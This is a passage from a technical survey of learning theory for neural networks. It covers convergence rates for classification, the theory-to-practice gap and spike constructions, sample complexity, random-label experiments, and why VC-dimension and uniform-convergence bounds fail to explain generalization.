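A network trained with the logistic loss implicitly estimates p by 1/(1 + exp(−f)). Its excess logistic risk is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated probabilities, which is most sensitive to errors when p is near 0 or 1. An error of 0.01 in the estimate adds about 0.0002 to the divergence when p = ½ and about 0.01 when p = 0. Inputs with p equal to 0 or 1 are the easiest to classify, but the ideal output for them, ln(p/(1 − p)), is infinite.

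The Tsybakov condition restricts p near ½ and usually does nothing about this. Yang and colleagues therefore add a condition that Bos and Schmidt-Hieber introduced in 2022. For some β between 0 and 1, the probabilities of p(X) ≤ t and of 1 − p(X) ≤ t must both be at most a constant times t^β. Every distribution satisfies this with β = 0, and β = 1 is possible if p stays away from 0 and 1. The excess logistic risk is then at most of order

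n^(−(1+β)r/((1+β)r+d)),

up to logarithms, for r < (d + 3)/2. The role of β is visible in the costs above. An error of size u costs about u² in the middle of the range and about u at its ends, and β controls how many inputs lie at the ends.

To get a bound on classification risk, we multiply the exponent by (q + 1)/(q + 2). The resulting exponent is the optimal r/(2r + d) when q = 0 and β = 1, but only r/(2r + 2d) when q = β = 0. For d = 10 and r = 1, halving the first bound takes 4,096 times as many examples, while halving the second takes about 4.2 million times as many.

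For images, the two conditions conflict. Zhang and colleagues argue that p is very close to 0 or 1 for most images, which makes a large q plausible. But having p so close to 0 or 1 also pushes β towards 0.

They conclude that networks trained with the logistic loss are suboptimal for classification, because such networks learn the exact value of p when only whether p is above or below ½ matters. This explanation is reasonable, but it rests on comparing two upper bounds, and the logistic one may be loose. Yang and colleagues argue more carefully that when β = 0, the rate for the excess logistic risk is already minimax, so bounding this risk cannot in general establish the optimal classification rate. The trained classifier might still reach that rate.

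### Explicit constants

Shen and colleagues aimed for bounds with explicit constants for networks that mix convolutional and fully connected layers. The constant in their bound grows only polynomially with d for the least-squares loss, but exponentially for the exponential loss, exp(−Yf(X)), because this loss is steep when Yf(X) is large and negative.

With the logistic loss, Shen and colleagues cut the ideal output off at a level T. This adds about exp(−T) to the risk, but the output can still be about exp(T) times as steep as p. They let T grow like ln ln n, which gives a bound of order 1/ln n, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of examples, for instance from 10,000 to 100 million. The slow rate comes from this choice, since the theorem of Yang and colleagues gives a bound that shrinks as a power of n even with β = 0. Shen and colleagues also propose a modified loss that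 never falls below a small positive value, so making a very confident output more confident doesn't lower the loss further. With this loss, their rate for r ≤ 1 is n^(−r/(0.75d+2r)).

The rates stated in these bounds leave out a factor in the estimation term, the largest output of any network in the class. If we treat that output as a constant, the estimation term for networks of fixed width and the least-squares loss is of order L^(3/4)/√n. The approximation term is of order L^(−4r/d). With d = 100 and r = 1, choosing L to balance the two would give an exponent of about 0.025, but Stone's lower bound allows no more than 2/102, or about 0.020. The largest output therefore cannot stay constant as the depth grows. It can be enormous, because the class allows weights that grow exponentially with depth.

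Their version for low-dimensional data lets images lie near the manifold, while the manifold theorem of Liu and colleagues requires them to lie exactly on it. But their version replaces d by a number of order m ln(d/ε)/ε², where m is the manifold's dimension and ε < 1. For m = 13, d = 784 and ε = ½, this is about 380, ignoring constant factors.

### A model of how images get their labels

Kohler and colleagues wanted to identify situations where convolution has an advantage, so they made an assumption about images. (They found it unclear how to use Yarotsky's theorem on equivariant maps for estimation.)

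Someone checking a photograph for a traffic sign might look at every part of it, judge how likely each part is to contain the sign, and go by the highest probability. In the hierarchical max-pooling model,

p(x) = the maximum of h(patch) over all patches of x,

where each patch is a square of 2^l by 2^l pixels. The function h works in l levels. It combines each block of four pixels into one number, then each block of four numbers into another, until one number is left. For an 8 by 8 patch, l is 3 and there are 16 + 4 + 1 = 21 combining functions, which may all differ. Each has four inputs and smoothness r₁. The general model has k such detectors and a function of smoothness r₂ that combines their results. This covers questions such as whether a photograph contains exactly three of five given signs.

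Their classifier runs k convolutional networks side by side, takes the maximum of each over all positions, and passes the results to a small fully connected network. They fit it by least squares to labels of 0 and 1 and predict 1 when the output is at least ½. If r₁ and r₂ are at least 1, the excess risk is at most

c √(ln d) (ln n)² max(n^(−r₁/(2r₁+4)), n^(−r₂/(2r₂+k))),

where d is the number of pixels and c depends on neither d nor n. With r₁ = r₂ = 1 and up to four detectors, the rate is n^(−1/6). Halving the bound then takes 64 times as many examples, ignoring logarithms, for an image of any size.

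The error bound depends only weakly on the number of pixels d, for three reasons. First, if the network approximates h to within δ on every patch, the maximum is also within δ, because changing each entry of a list by at most δ changes the largest entry by at most δ. Second, the network uses the same filters at every position, so a larger image needs no extra weights. Third, the covering-number bound must control about nd outputs instead of n, one per position for each example, but it depends only on the logarithm of this count. The square root in the plug-in bound turns ln d into √(ln d), which rises only from 2.6 to 3.3 when the image grows from 28 by 28 to 224 by 224 pixels. The corresponding bound for fully connected networks depends linearly on d.

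The size of the network still depends on the size of the patch. Each convolutional network has (4^l − 1)/3 blocks of layers, which get deeper as n grows, and (2 · 4^l + 4)/3 channels, plus a constant. Leaving out the constant, that is 21 blocks and 44 channels for 8 by 8 patches, and 341 blocks and 684 channels for 32 by 32. If we photograph the same scene at twice the resolution, the sign covers twice as many pixels in each direction, l rises by one, and both numbers grow about fourfold. A larger image therefore doesn't require more blocks or channels if the object stays the same size in pixels, but a sharper image of the same object does.

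Kohler and colleagues tested the convolutional classifier on artificial 32 by 32 images of three shapes with random sizes, rotations and shades of grey. It had to detect whether any shape was a circle. With 1,000 training images, its median error was 5%, compared with 46% for a fully connected network and 42% for the best competitor, a support vector machine. The advantage was much smaller on photographs of cars and ships from CIFAR-10, converted to grey. After training on 2,000 images, the convolutional classifier misclassified 16% of new images, compared with 22% for both the fully connected network and a random forest.

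### Optimal rates for compositional probabilities

Zhang and colleagues treat a wider class of distributions, in which p is a composition of several layers of functions. Each component either takes the maximum of some of its inputs or is a function of smoothness r that depends on at most v of them. For r ≥ 1, the minimax rate is

n^(−(q+1)r/((q+2)r+v)),

which is the formula of Yang and colleagues with v in place of d. (For r < 1, every extra layer reduces the effective smoothness.) The constant in the upper bound still depends on d. With v = 4, r = 1 and q = 0, the rate is n^(−1/6), as in the max-pooling model with up to four detectors. With q = 1 it improves to n^(−2/7), and halving the error takes about 11 times as many examples instead of 64.

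Fully connected ReLU networks trained with the hinge loss also reach this rate, up to logarithmic factors, so the rate shows no advantage for convolution. When q = ∞, the bound is of order ln(n)/n. The network's width and depth need not grow with n in this case, because more accuracy doesn't help once the network gets the sign right on both sides of the gap.

The paper also explains why Kohler and Langer's earlier analysis of convolutional networks, for the logistic loss and a max-pooling model, gave a classification rate no better than n^(−1/8). Their proof uses the slower bound in terms of Δ, the largest gap between true and training risk. The conversion from logistic to classification risk and the dependence on the network's size slow the rate further.

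### Checking the assumptions on real images

Most image datasets have one label per image and no repeated images, so they contain no direct measurement of p(x). Asking many people to label each image would help. If 50 people label an image and split evenly, the standard error is about 0.07 for p and 0.14 for η. These errors are too large to determine how often |η| is below 0.1, and q depends on how often |η| is below t as t goes to zero.

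Even exact values of η for a million images would not determine q, because if none of the values is zero, every finite q fits the data with a large enough c. Fixing both constants gives a testable claim. For example, with q = 10 and c = 1, at most about 0.1% of images may have a p between 0.25 and 0.75. It is plausible that most images are unambiguous, but q depends on the rare ones that are not. The exponent β is no easier to measure, since 50 unanimous labels for an image are still compatible with a 5% chance of the other label.

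Smoothness has the same weakness. For any finite set of values at distinct images, there is an infinitely smooth function that matches them, so data can rule out a value of r only together with a bound on the derivatives. For example, if two images at distance D have firmly opposite labels, then η has a slope of at least about 2/D somewhere between them.

The max-pooling model makes more specific predictions. With a single detector, p cannot fall when we change pixels outside the highest-scoring patch. An experimenter could test this by pasting the same car into many backgrounds and checking whether people become less likely to label the image a car. The model also treats the two classes differently. If the probability of "car" is a maximum over patches, the probability of "ship" is one minus that maximum, so the single-detector model may no longer hold if the labels are swapped. Kohler and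 colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which parameters, if any, would fit the photographs, and they tried only one and two detectors.

The error rate itself is much easier to check. On the 10,000 test photographs it is 16%, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. This estimate assumes only that the photographs are an independent sample from the relevant distribution. It measures the classifier's risk but not its excess risk, because nobody knows the error of the Bayes classifier on these photographs.

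## Limits on learning from samples when good approximations exist

On a Hölder ball, greater smoothness improves both the approximation rate and the learning rate. In general, though, a function that small networks approximate well may still take many examples to learn. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) proved in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* that, for any exponent a, however large, there is a class of functions that networks approximate with error W^(−a) but that no method can learn quickly from samples.

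### The class and the learner

A function f from the cube [0, 1]^d to [−1, 1] belongs to the class if, for every whole number W, some ReLU network with at most W non-zero weights approximates f with a uniform error of at most W^(−a). The network may have at most L hidden layers, and no weight may exceed about W^θ in absolute value. With θ = 0, the weights stay bounded as the network grows. When a = 10, doubling W divides the guaranteed error by 1,024.

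The learner knows a, L and θ and receives the exact values of f at n points. It may choose the points, including at random, and process the values in any way, with unlimited computing time. This setting is much easier for the learner than ordinary statistical learning, where labels are noisy and the inputs come from an unknown distribution. The allowed methods include gradient descent on a network and methods that use no network. A lower bound that holds for all of them is due to a lack of information in the samples, regardless of the training algorithm.

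### A spike that every sample misses

Choose a point y in the cube and a large number M. For each coordinate j, the hat function

h_j(x) = max(0, 1 − M|x_j − y_j|)

equals 1 when x_j = y_j and falls to zero at a distance of 1/M. The spike is

S(x) = max(0, h_1(x) + … + h_d(x) − (d − 1)).

At y, every hat equals 1, and so does S. If any coordinate differs from the corresponding coordinate of y by at least 1/M, its hat is 0, the others add up to at most d − 1, and so S is 0. For example, let d = 2, M = 10 and y = (0.5, 0.5). At (0.52, 0.53), the hats are 0.8 and 0.7, so S = 0.5. At (0.52, 0.65), they are 0.8 and 0, so S = 0.

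Each hat takes three ReLU neurons, and one neuron in a second hidden layer combines them. For d = 10, a network with at most 92 weights therefore computes S exactly, however narrow the spike. But some of those weights are of order M. If no weight may exceed 1, the network has to build up steepness by adding many copies of the same neuron. In general, W weights can produce a slope of order W^γ at most, where

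γ = θ(L + 1) + ⌊(L + 1)/2⌋.

Each of the L + 1 layers of weights can multiply a slope by the largest weight, W^θ, and every second layer can also sum about W copies of it.

Now scale the spike to a height h, which makes its slope hM. Ignoring constants, a network can represent it exactly once W^γ reaches hM. Smaller networks can output zero, with an error of h, and this satisfies the condition as long as h is at most W^(−a). Setting W^γ = hM and h = W^(−a) gives the greatest possible height,

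h = M^(−a/(a+γ)).

The last step is to place the spike where there are no samples. With 1,000 samples in ten dimensions, the spike doesn't have to be narrow. There are 4^10, or about a million, cells of side ¼, so at least 99.9% of them contain no sample. A spike that fits inside an empty cell is zero at every sample point, and so is its negative. The learner receives 1,000 zeros in both cases and returns the same function, which must be wrong by at least h for one of the two targets. In general, M is of order n^(1/d), so the error is at least of order n^(−a/(d(a+γ))).

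Random sampling does not help, because any n points miss most of the cells and so usually miss a spike in a randomly chosen cell. The difficulty also does not come from the discontinuous choice of weights that very deep networks need for their fastest rates, since with θ = 0 the network that produces the spike has bounded weights and only two hidden layers.

### The exact rate for uniform error

Grohs and Voigtlaender also showed that a learner can match this lower bound. The learner samples f on a regular grid and picks any function in the class that agrees with the samples. Some network with W weights is within about W^(−a) of that function, and at the grid points it must be close to the network that best approximates f. Between grid points, the difference between the two networks can grow by at most their slope times the grid spacing, a product of order W^γ n^(−1/d). Choosing W so that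 this is of the same order as W^(−a) gives the same exponent as the spike.

For L ≥ 2, the best possible uniform error therefore falls like n^(−β), apart from factors that grow or shrink more slowly than any power of n, with

β = (1/d) · a/(a + γ).

For a network with two hidden layers and bounded weights, if d = 10 and a = 10, then γ = 1 and β is about 0.09. Halving the error takes 2^11 = 2,048 times as many samples but only 2^0.1 times as many weights, an increase of 7%. The table shows how the other limits on the network affect the result for the same d and a.

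| Hidden layers | Largest weight | γ | β | Factor in samples to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | constant | 1 | 0.091 | 2,048 |
| 2 | W | 4 | 0.071 | 16,384 |
| 9 | constant | 5 | 0.067 | 32,768 |
| 9 | W | 15 | 0.040 | about 34 million |
| unlimited | any | infinite | 0 | no fixed factor |

Looser limits allow steeper spikes and make learning harder. Increasing a hardly helps, because the factor 2^(d(1+γ/a)) never falls below 2^d, which is 1,024 here. Grohs and Voigtlaender add that the obstacle remains under weight decay, a common form of regularisation that keeps the sum of squared weights small.

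The exponent describes what happens as n goes to infinity, and in this example n must be extremely large before it applies. With a = 10, every function in the class is within 10^(−10) of some network with ten weights. Ten weights cannot isolate a spot in ten dimensions, so the height of a ten-dimensional spike is at most of order 10^(−10). The constants in the published proof lower this to about 10^(−26). The factor of 2,048 is therefore uninformative for someone who wants an error of 0.01.

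### Mean-square and other average errors

The uniform error is a harsh measure for a spike that fills roughly one part in n of the cube. Even if its height were 1, the mean-square error from missing it would be about 1/n, and the root-mean-square error n^(−1/2). For the root-mean-square error, Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that the best exponent lies between

a/(2a + 2) and ½ + a/(a + γ).

The lower end approaches ½ as a grows, whatever the dimension. It is close to a/(2a + 1), the value the toy model gives for a squared approximation error of k^(−2a). So the class is learnable on average at a reasonable rate, although the theorem does not give an efficient algorithm. The upper end is below 3/2 for every a, so a large gap remains when the approximation exponent is 10.

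Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, lowered the upper end and covered a whole family of error measures. They average the pth power of the error over the cube and take the pth root, so p = 2 gives the root-mean-square error and p = ∞ the uniform error. For weights of at most 1, the exponent cannot exceed

1/p + (1/d) · a/(a + γ).

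Their proof is simpler because it uses one spike in a random position. They place a small cube around each sample, extending n^(−1/d)/4 in every direction. Together the n small cubes fill at most 2^(−d) of the large cube, so the spike's random centre lies outside all of them with a probability of at least ½. Giving the spike a random sign then forces an error, as before.

For d = 10, a = 10 and γ = 1, the exponent for the root-mean-square error is now known to lie between 0.45 and 0.59. The older upper limit was 1.41. Halving this error takes between 3.2 and 4.6 times as many samples, compared with 2,048 times for the uniform error. Grohs and colleagues leave open whether their upper bound can be lowered further towards 1/p.

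The result also extends to neural operators, which are networks whose input is a function. An engineer might train one to map the initial temperature along a rod to the temperature an hour later. Such inputs have infinitely many dimensions, so the term with 1/d disappears. For two common designs, deep operator networks and a family that includes the Fourier neural operator, the exponent is at most 1/p however fast the approximation rate is. If the error has to be small for every input function in a compact set, the exponent is zero.

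### Why polynomials have no such gap

Grohs and Voigtlaender contrast their class with the Sobolev ball of smoothness r. Polynomials of degree k approximate its members with a uniform error of order k^(−r) and have about k^d coefficients, so the error is of order P^(−r/d) in the number of coefficients P. Exact values at n points also allow an error of order n^(−r/d), by a classical theorem. (Stone's minimax rate is slower because it allows for noisy labels.) With d = 10 and r = 100, r/d is 10, so halving the error takes about 7% more coefficients in the first case and 7% more samples in the second.

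The spike argument also applies to the Sobolev ball, but it gives only a weak limit on learning there, because a spike of width 1/M can be only about M^(−r) high, or M^(−100) in this example. In the network class, the spike can be M^(−10/11) high, because a ReLU network needs a moderate number of extra weights to make it steep and none to make its corners sharp.

Grohs and Voigtlaender show that the network class is small in the sense that about B bits are enough to describe any member to within roughly B^(−a). A spike takes only d + 2 numbers to describe, which give its centre, width and height. But a sample that misses the spike gives almost no information about where it is, and there are exponentially many possible locations.

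They conclude that their findings "disqualify deep learning based methods" where high uniform accuracy is needed, at least if the user knows only that networks approximate the target well. The lower bound holds for every method, so a polynomial fit would miss the spikes too. Classical methods do better when the user knows that the target is smooth, but the user could also use that knowledge to design a better network.

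### Sample counts for learning a network

An exponent for fixed d does not limit how the constants depend on d. *Approximation of Functions* (2026) defines the curse of dimensionality as the number of samples needed for some fixed error having to grow exponentially with d. Establishing this requires explicit constants, which Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) supplied in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*. Their target functions are ReLU networks of a known architecture, so the approximation error is zero.

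Suppose the target has L ≥ 2 hidden layers of width at most 3d and no weight exceeds c. To guarantee a uniform error of 1/1,024, a learner needs at least

2^d · c^(d(L+1)) · (3d)^(d(L−1))

samples. For d = 15, c = 2 and six hidden layers, this is about 10^160, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A network of this size has only 11,116 weights. The learner may even choose each point after seeing the earlier values. This gains nothing against a hidden spike, because every answer is zero and the learner has nothing to adapt to. Unlike many hardness results for neural networks, the theorem relies on no unproved conjecture from cryptography or complexity theory.

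The figure of 10^160 depends heavily on the scale of the outputs. With weights of up to 2 and layers of width 45, a network in this class can produce values of about 10^13, so an error of 1/1,024 is less than one part in 10^16 of the possible range. If the permitted error is more than about three millionths of the largest possible output, the bound drops below one sample. Berner and colleagues note that the exponential growth with d is visible only for very small errors.

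For the mean-square error, standard covering-number arguments show that the number of samples an empirical risk minimiser needs grows only polynomially with d.

Berner and colleagues also ran 8,640 training experiments. They drew 40 "teacher" networks with random weights for each of the input dimensions 1 and 3, and trained "student" networks on between 100 and 100,000 values of each teacher. The students varied in width, batch size and random seed. The maximum error was consistently well above the average error. In one case with 100 samples, the maximum error was 0.0027 and the root-mean-square error was 0.00039. The difference came from spikes in the teacher that fell between the samples, so such spikes do occur in random networks. The experiments cannot confirm exponential growth with dimension because they stop at d = 3. Berner and colleagues leave open whether the worst case is typical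 in higher dimensions.

### What trained networks achieved

The phrase "theory-to-practice gap" comes from earlier experiments in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation* (Adcock and Dexter, 2020). Adcock and Dexter trained fully connected ReLU networks on exact values of known functions, mostly at up to about 1,000 random points. They tried up to 20 hidden layers and many widths, and repeated each run 20 times with fresh points. They trained with Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent, and stopped most runs when the loss reached 5 × 10^(−7) or after 50,000 passes through the data. They measured the relative error, the root-mean-square error divided by the root-mean-square size of the target, using almost 1.9 million test points in eight dimensions.

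The competing method was compressed sensing. It starts with about 3,000 polynomials, more than there are samples, and searches for a combination that fits the data while keeping a weighted sum of the coefficients' absolute values small. This favours solutions in which most coefficients are close to zero.

| Target | Compressed sensing | Best networks |
|---|---|---|
| Very smooth, eight variables | nearly 8 correct digits | 3 correct digits |
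| Less smooth, eight variables | relative error about 0.02 | relative error about 0.004 |
| Step across a diagonal plane, two or four variables | does not converge | at most 2 correct digits |

The smooth target, exp(−(cos x₁ + … + cos x₈)/64), barely varies when each variable is between −1 and 1. Predicting its average everywhere already gives a relative error of about 0.006. The trained networks reached about three digits of accuracy, so they improved on that constant prediction by a factor of only about six.

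A ReLU network with five non-zero weights can approximate a step function along one coordinate as closely as desired if one weight can grow without limit. The weights of the trained networks never became large enough for high accuracy. Adcock and Dexter suggest that the weights started too close to zero, and the learning rate decayed too quickly, for training to reach such large values.

The theorem of Grohs and Voigtlaender concerns targets for which the samples are inadequate, so it does not explain why the networks in Adcock and Dexter's experiments were less accurate than compressed sensing on the smooth target. Compressed sensing obtained nearly eight digits from the same kind of data, so the samples held enough information for a method that searches for smooth functions. The networks were less accurate because training either did not fit the samples closely enough or did not find a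 good network among those that fit them. The two results are often taken together, and Grohs and Voigtlaender describe their work as a proof of the gap that Adcock and Dexter observed.

Adcock and Dexter proved that a network can learn smooth functions from samples with the same guarantee as compressed sensing. The network's fixed layers approximate polynomials, and training only chooses how to combine them, using a loss borrowed from compressed sensing. Like compressed sensing, the network does badly on functions with jumps. Its training also differs greatly from normal practice.

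### From fully connected to convolutional networks

Uniform error is rarely the relevant measure for image classification because it covers every pattern of pixels in the cube, including static that no camera would record. A large error in a region without photographs adds nothing to the probability of a wrong label. Such errors matter more if an adversary can choose the input, or if the images in use differ from those in training.

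The theorems above concern fully connected networks, but the lower bound also holds for convolutional networks with image-wide filters. Petersen and Voigtlaender's conversion turns a fully connected network into a convolutional network of this type, keeping the depth and at most doubling the number of weights. Any spike that a fully connected network can produce is therefore the first output of a convolutional network of about the same size, so the class defined by these convolutional networks is at least as hard to learn, up to constants.

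Exact shift invariance does not remove this limit either. If the network adds up its outputs over all positions, the target has a copy of the spike for every shift of the image, so one sample can rule out up to d locations instead of one, where d is the number of pixels. For an image of 784 pixels, this reduces the number of samples needed by at most a factor of 784. Halving the uniform error still multiplies that number by at least 2^784.

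Networks with short filters, the kind that engineers train, need a new proof. It would have to establish how high a narrow spike a network with W shared weights can produce, and how steep the network's output can be. The slope is easy to bound for the six-channel networks of Yang and colleagues, because their limit M on the product of the layer sizes also limits the slope. The spike's height is harder to establish, because Yang and colleagues' construction reproduces networks with one hidden layer, while the spike needs two, and Grohs and Voigtlaender did not settle the case of one hidden layer. The depth of these convolutional networks also grows with W, so the formula for γ, which assumes a fixed maximum depth, no longer applies.

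Even changing the activation function takes a fair amount of work. In *Sampling Complexity of Deep Approximation Spaces*, Abdeljawad and Grohs (2023) replaced the ReLU with its square, max(0, x)². They needed a new spike and a new bound on the slope, and their upper and lower bounds no longer match. For very large a, the exponent for the uniform error is known only to lie between 1/d and 8/d.

In 2022, Berner and colleagues listed convolutional networks as future work, and nobody appears to have published the extension to short filters since. The closest result is for Fourier neural operators, whose layers perform convolutions, but on functions over a continuous domain instead of images with a fixed number of pixels.

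## Networks with more weights than training examples

The learning guarantees for convolutional networks require the network to be small relative to the data. For a target with d = 10 and r = 1, the regression theorem of Yang and colleagues requires on the order of n^(5/6) weights, or about 8,000 for 50,000 examples. Lin proved a similar theorem for networks with max-pooling, which reach the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the depth is of order n^(d/(4r+2d)). That is about 91 layers in this example, and it always grows more slowly than √n. People usually train far larger networks on images. Even a small one with 1.4 million weights has 28 weights for each of 50,000 images, so an estimation term of order W/n gives no information.

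Large networks also tend to interpolate, meaning they fit every training label. If the labels are noisy and the Bayes classifier is wrong on 10% of new images, an interpolating network has a training error of zero and a true error of at least 10%, however many examples there are. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that no bound on the gap between the two errors can then fall below the noise level. A proof that relies on the gap vanishing therefore cannot cover such a network.

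### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, then replaced every label with a random choice among the ten categories and trained again with the same settings. The table gives the errors for networks trained without weight decay or artificially altered copies of the images.

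| Network | Weights | True labels: training error | True labels: test error | Random labels: training error | Random labels: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 0% | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 0% | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 0% | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

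The networks trained on random labels did no better on new images than guessing, which gives a test error of 90%. Yet they fitted the training set almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network also fitted 95.2% of about 1.28 million random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks could also fit the labels of training images made of pure noise.

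The architecture, the number of weights and the training method are the same for both sets of labels, so a bound that depends only on these must allow for a gap of 90 percentage points. Such a bound cannot explain a test error of 14%. Explicit regularisation does not explain this error either, since random cropping and weight decay reduced Inception's test error only from 14.3% to 11.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs. The proof projects the inputs onto a line on which they all land in different places, and puts the crease of one neuron just before each of them. Suppose they land at 1, 2 and 3, with labels 1, −1 and 1. The function

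σ(x) − 3σ(x − 1) + 4σ(x − 2)

fits all three. The first neuron alone fits the first label, and each later neuron corrects the next label without disturbing the earlier ones. For 50,000 colour images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, as in the experiments, 2n + d is 102,352, less than a tenth of the weights in any of the four networks.

Later work found the same behaviour outside neural networks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reports that a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that assigns probabilities directly to functions, also fits CIFAR-10 with altered labels perfectly and still predicts reasonably well. Its accuracy falls steadily as the share of altered labels rises. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks trained on random labels still learn properties of the images, and that this training can either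 help or hurt later training on real labels.

In many experiments, test error falls as the model grows, rises until the model is just large enough to fit the training data, and then falls again. This pattern, called "double descent", differs from the toy model with error k^(−2) + k/n, where test error keeps rising once it starts to rise. Belkin and coauthors made double descent widely known in 2019, but Wilson traces it back to work from 1989.

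### The VC dimension of a small AlexNet

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that a ReLU network with W weights in L layers, counting the output layer, has a VC dimension of at most order

WL ln W.

For suitable architectures, it is at least of order WL ln(W/L), so the upper bound is nearly the best possible.

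The small AlexNet has two convolutional and three fully connected layers, with 1,387,786 weights in total, so WL ln W is about 98 million. Bartlett and colleagues also give a version with explicit constants, in which weights near the input count more because they affect more layers. This version requires the number of units in each layer, so we assume 64 channels in each convolutional layer, which reproduces the published number of weights exactly. The bound is then about 100 million for a single yes-or-no output. This calculation leaves out pooling and the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals and fall outside the theorem. The theorem also assumes that each connection has its own weight, although the proof technique should extend to shared weights.

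For a network with VC dimension V trained on n images, the gap between training and test error is at most of order √(V/n). With V = 100 million and n = 50,000, this bound is about 45, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take ten billion images, ignoring constants.

Sharper constants would not make the bound useful. The network fitted random labels, which suggests that it can fit most labellings of its 50,000 training images. Even if its VC dimension V were only 50,000, √(V/n) would be 1.

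### Distance from the starting weights

Training usually changes the weights of a large network only slightly, so it may reach only a small part of what the architecture can represent. This idea has led to bounds on generalization error that depend on how far the weights move from their starting values. *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks* (Long and Sedghi, 2019) proves such a bound for networks with shared filters.

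In their basic setting, every layer has J channels and s by s filters, so W = Ls²J². The length of an input, as a vector, is at most 1. The size of a layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch a signal, and every layer starts with size 1. Let β be the sum, over all layers, of the size of the change that training makes. The loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most λ times the change in the output. If β is at least 5, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

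test loss ≤ training loss + C √((W(β + ln λ) + ln(1/δ))/n)

for every network within distance β of the start. Long and Sedghi do not specify the constant C.

Like the covering bound of Yang and colleagues, the proof starts by bounding how sensitive the output is to the weights. If layer i changes by β_i, it can stretch a signal by at most 1 + β_i. All the layers together stretch it by at most (1 + β/L)^L, which is less than e^β. A further small change to the weights therefore changes the loss by at most λe^β times the size of that change. The covering bound depends on the logarithm of this factor, which turns e^β into β.

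An earlier bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky multiplies the layers' spectral norms without taking a logarithm. Long and Sedghi compare it with their own bound for a network whose layers start as the identity, after every entry of its s by s filters has grown by 1/s². With ten layers, 64 channels and 3 by 3 filters, the earlier bound contains a factor of 65^10, or about 10^18. Long and Sedghi's bound does not depend on the number of pixels, because it counts each shared weight only once.

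But the new bound is still uninformative in this example. The network has 368,640 weights and β = 640, so with 50,000 examples the square root is about 69, before multiplying by C. Even β = 5 gives about 6. *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (2019) objects that a bound of this kind still grows with the number of weights even when training has barely changed them. Long and Sedghi also give a version for β below 5, whose main term is βλ√(W/n). This term shrinks to zero with β, but for this network it is less than 1 only if βλ is below about 0.37, again ignoring C.

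Long and Sedghi also trained ten-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10. The gap between training and test error rose with the product of the number of weights, W, and the distance the weights moved from their initial values. The weights moved less in wider networks, and the gap changed little with width. These results agree with the general form of the bound but do not provide a numerical guarantee.

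The size of the weights alone can also be a poor guide to test error. Zhang and colleagues fitted the handwritten digits of MNIST exactly with a kernel method, which is linear in a fixed set of features, and chose the solution with the smallest weights. The weight vector had norm 220, and the test error was 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with wavelets raised the norm to 390 but halved the error.

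### Why uniform bounds can fail

These bounds all limit Δ, the largest gap between true and training loss for any function in a class. This approach is called uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that the approach itself may be why such bounds fail to explain generalization.

Nagarajan and Kolter first trained fully connected networks on MNIST with different numbers of examples. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the distance between the starting and trained weights grew at least like n^0.4. Two published bounds based on quantities like this distance grew like n^0.68. With ten times as many examples, the error was about 2.7 times smaller and the bounds were nearly five times larger. They updated the weights after every example, and they report that the bounds behave better when each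 update uses a larger batch. They did not test Long and Sedghi's bound. If β also grew like n^0.4, that bound would still fall, but only like n^(−0.3).

Their main theorem is about a linear classifier trained on n examples. Each input has a few informative coordinates, equal to 2yu, where y is the label (1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The other D coordinates are a vector z of Gaussian noise with a squared length of about 32. The weights start at zero, and gradient descent takes one step for each example. The learned weights are then 2nu on the informative coordinates and the sum of yz over the training set on the noisy coordinates.

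On a new example, the informative part pushes the output towards the correct label by 2nu · 2u = 4. If D = 1,024n, the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, so the classifier gets about three new examples in 100,000 wrong. On a training example, the weights contain that example's own noise vector, which adds another 32 towards the correct label. Reversing the sign of the noise in a training example turns 4 + 32 into 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong.

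The reversed training set is as likely as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform bound may fail on a small fraction of training sets, but it must hold for every classifier on all the others, so it cannot exclude a different reversed set for each classifier. Some trained classifier therefore has an error of 1 on some typical training set and a true error near 0. The best uniform bound on the gap between these errors is close to 1, even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all of them accurate.

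Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The network had low error on random test points, but when Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains why the examples above do not contradict the classical theorem that a class of classifiers is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. Learnability is a requirement over all distributions, while the examples concern one algorithm and one distribution.

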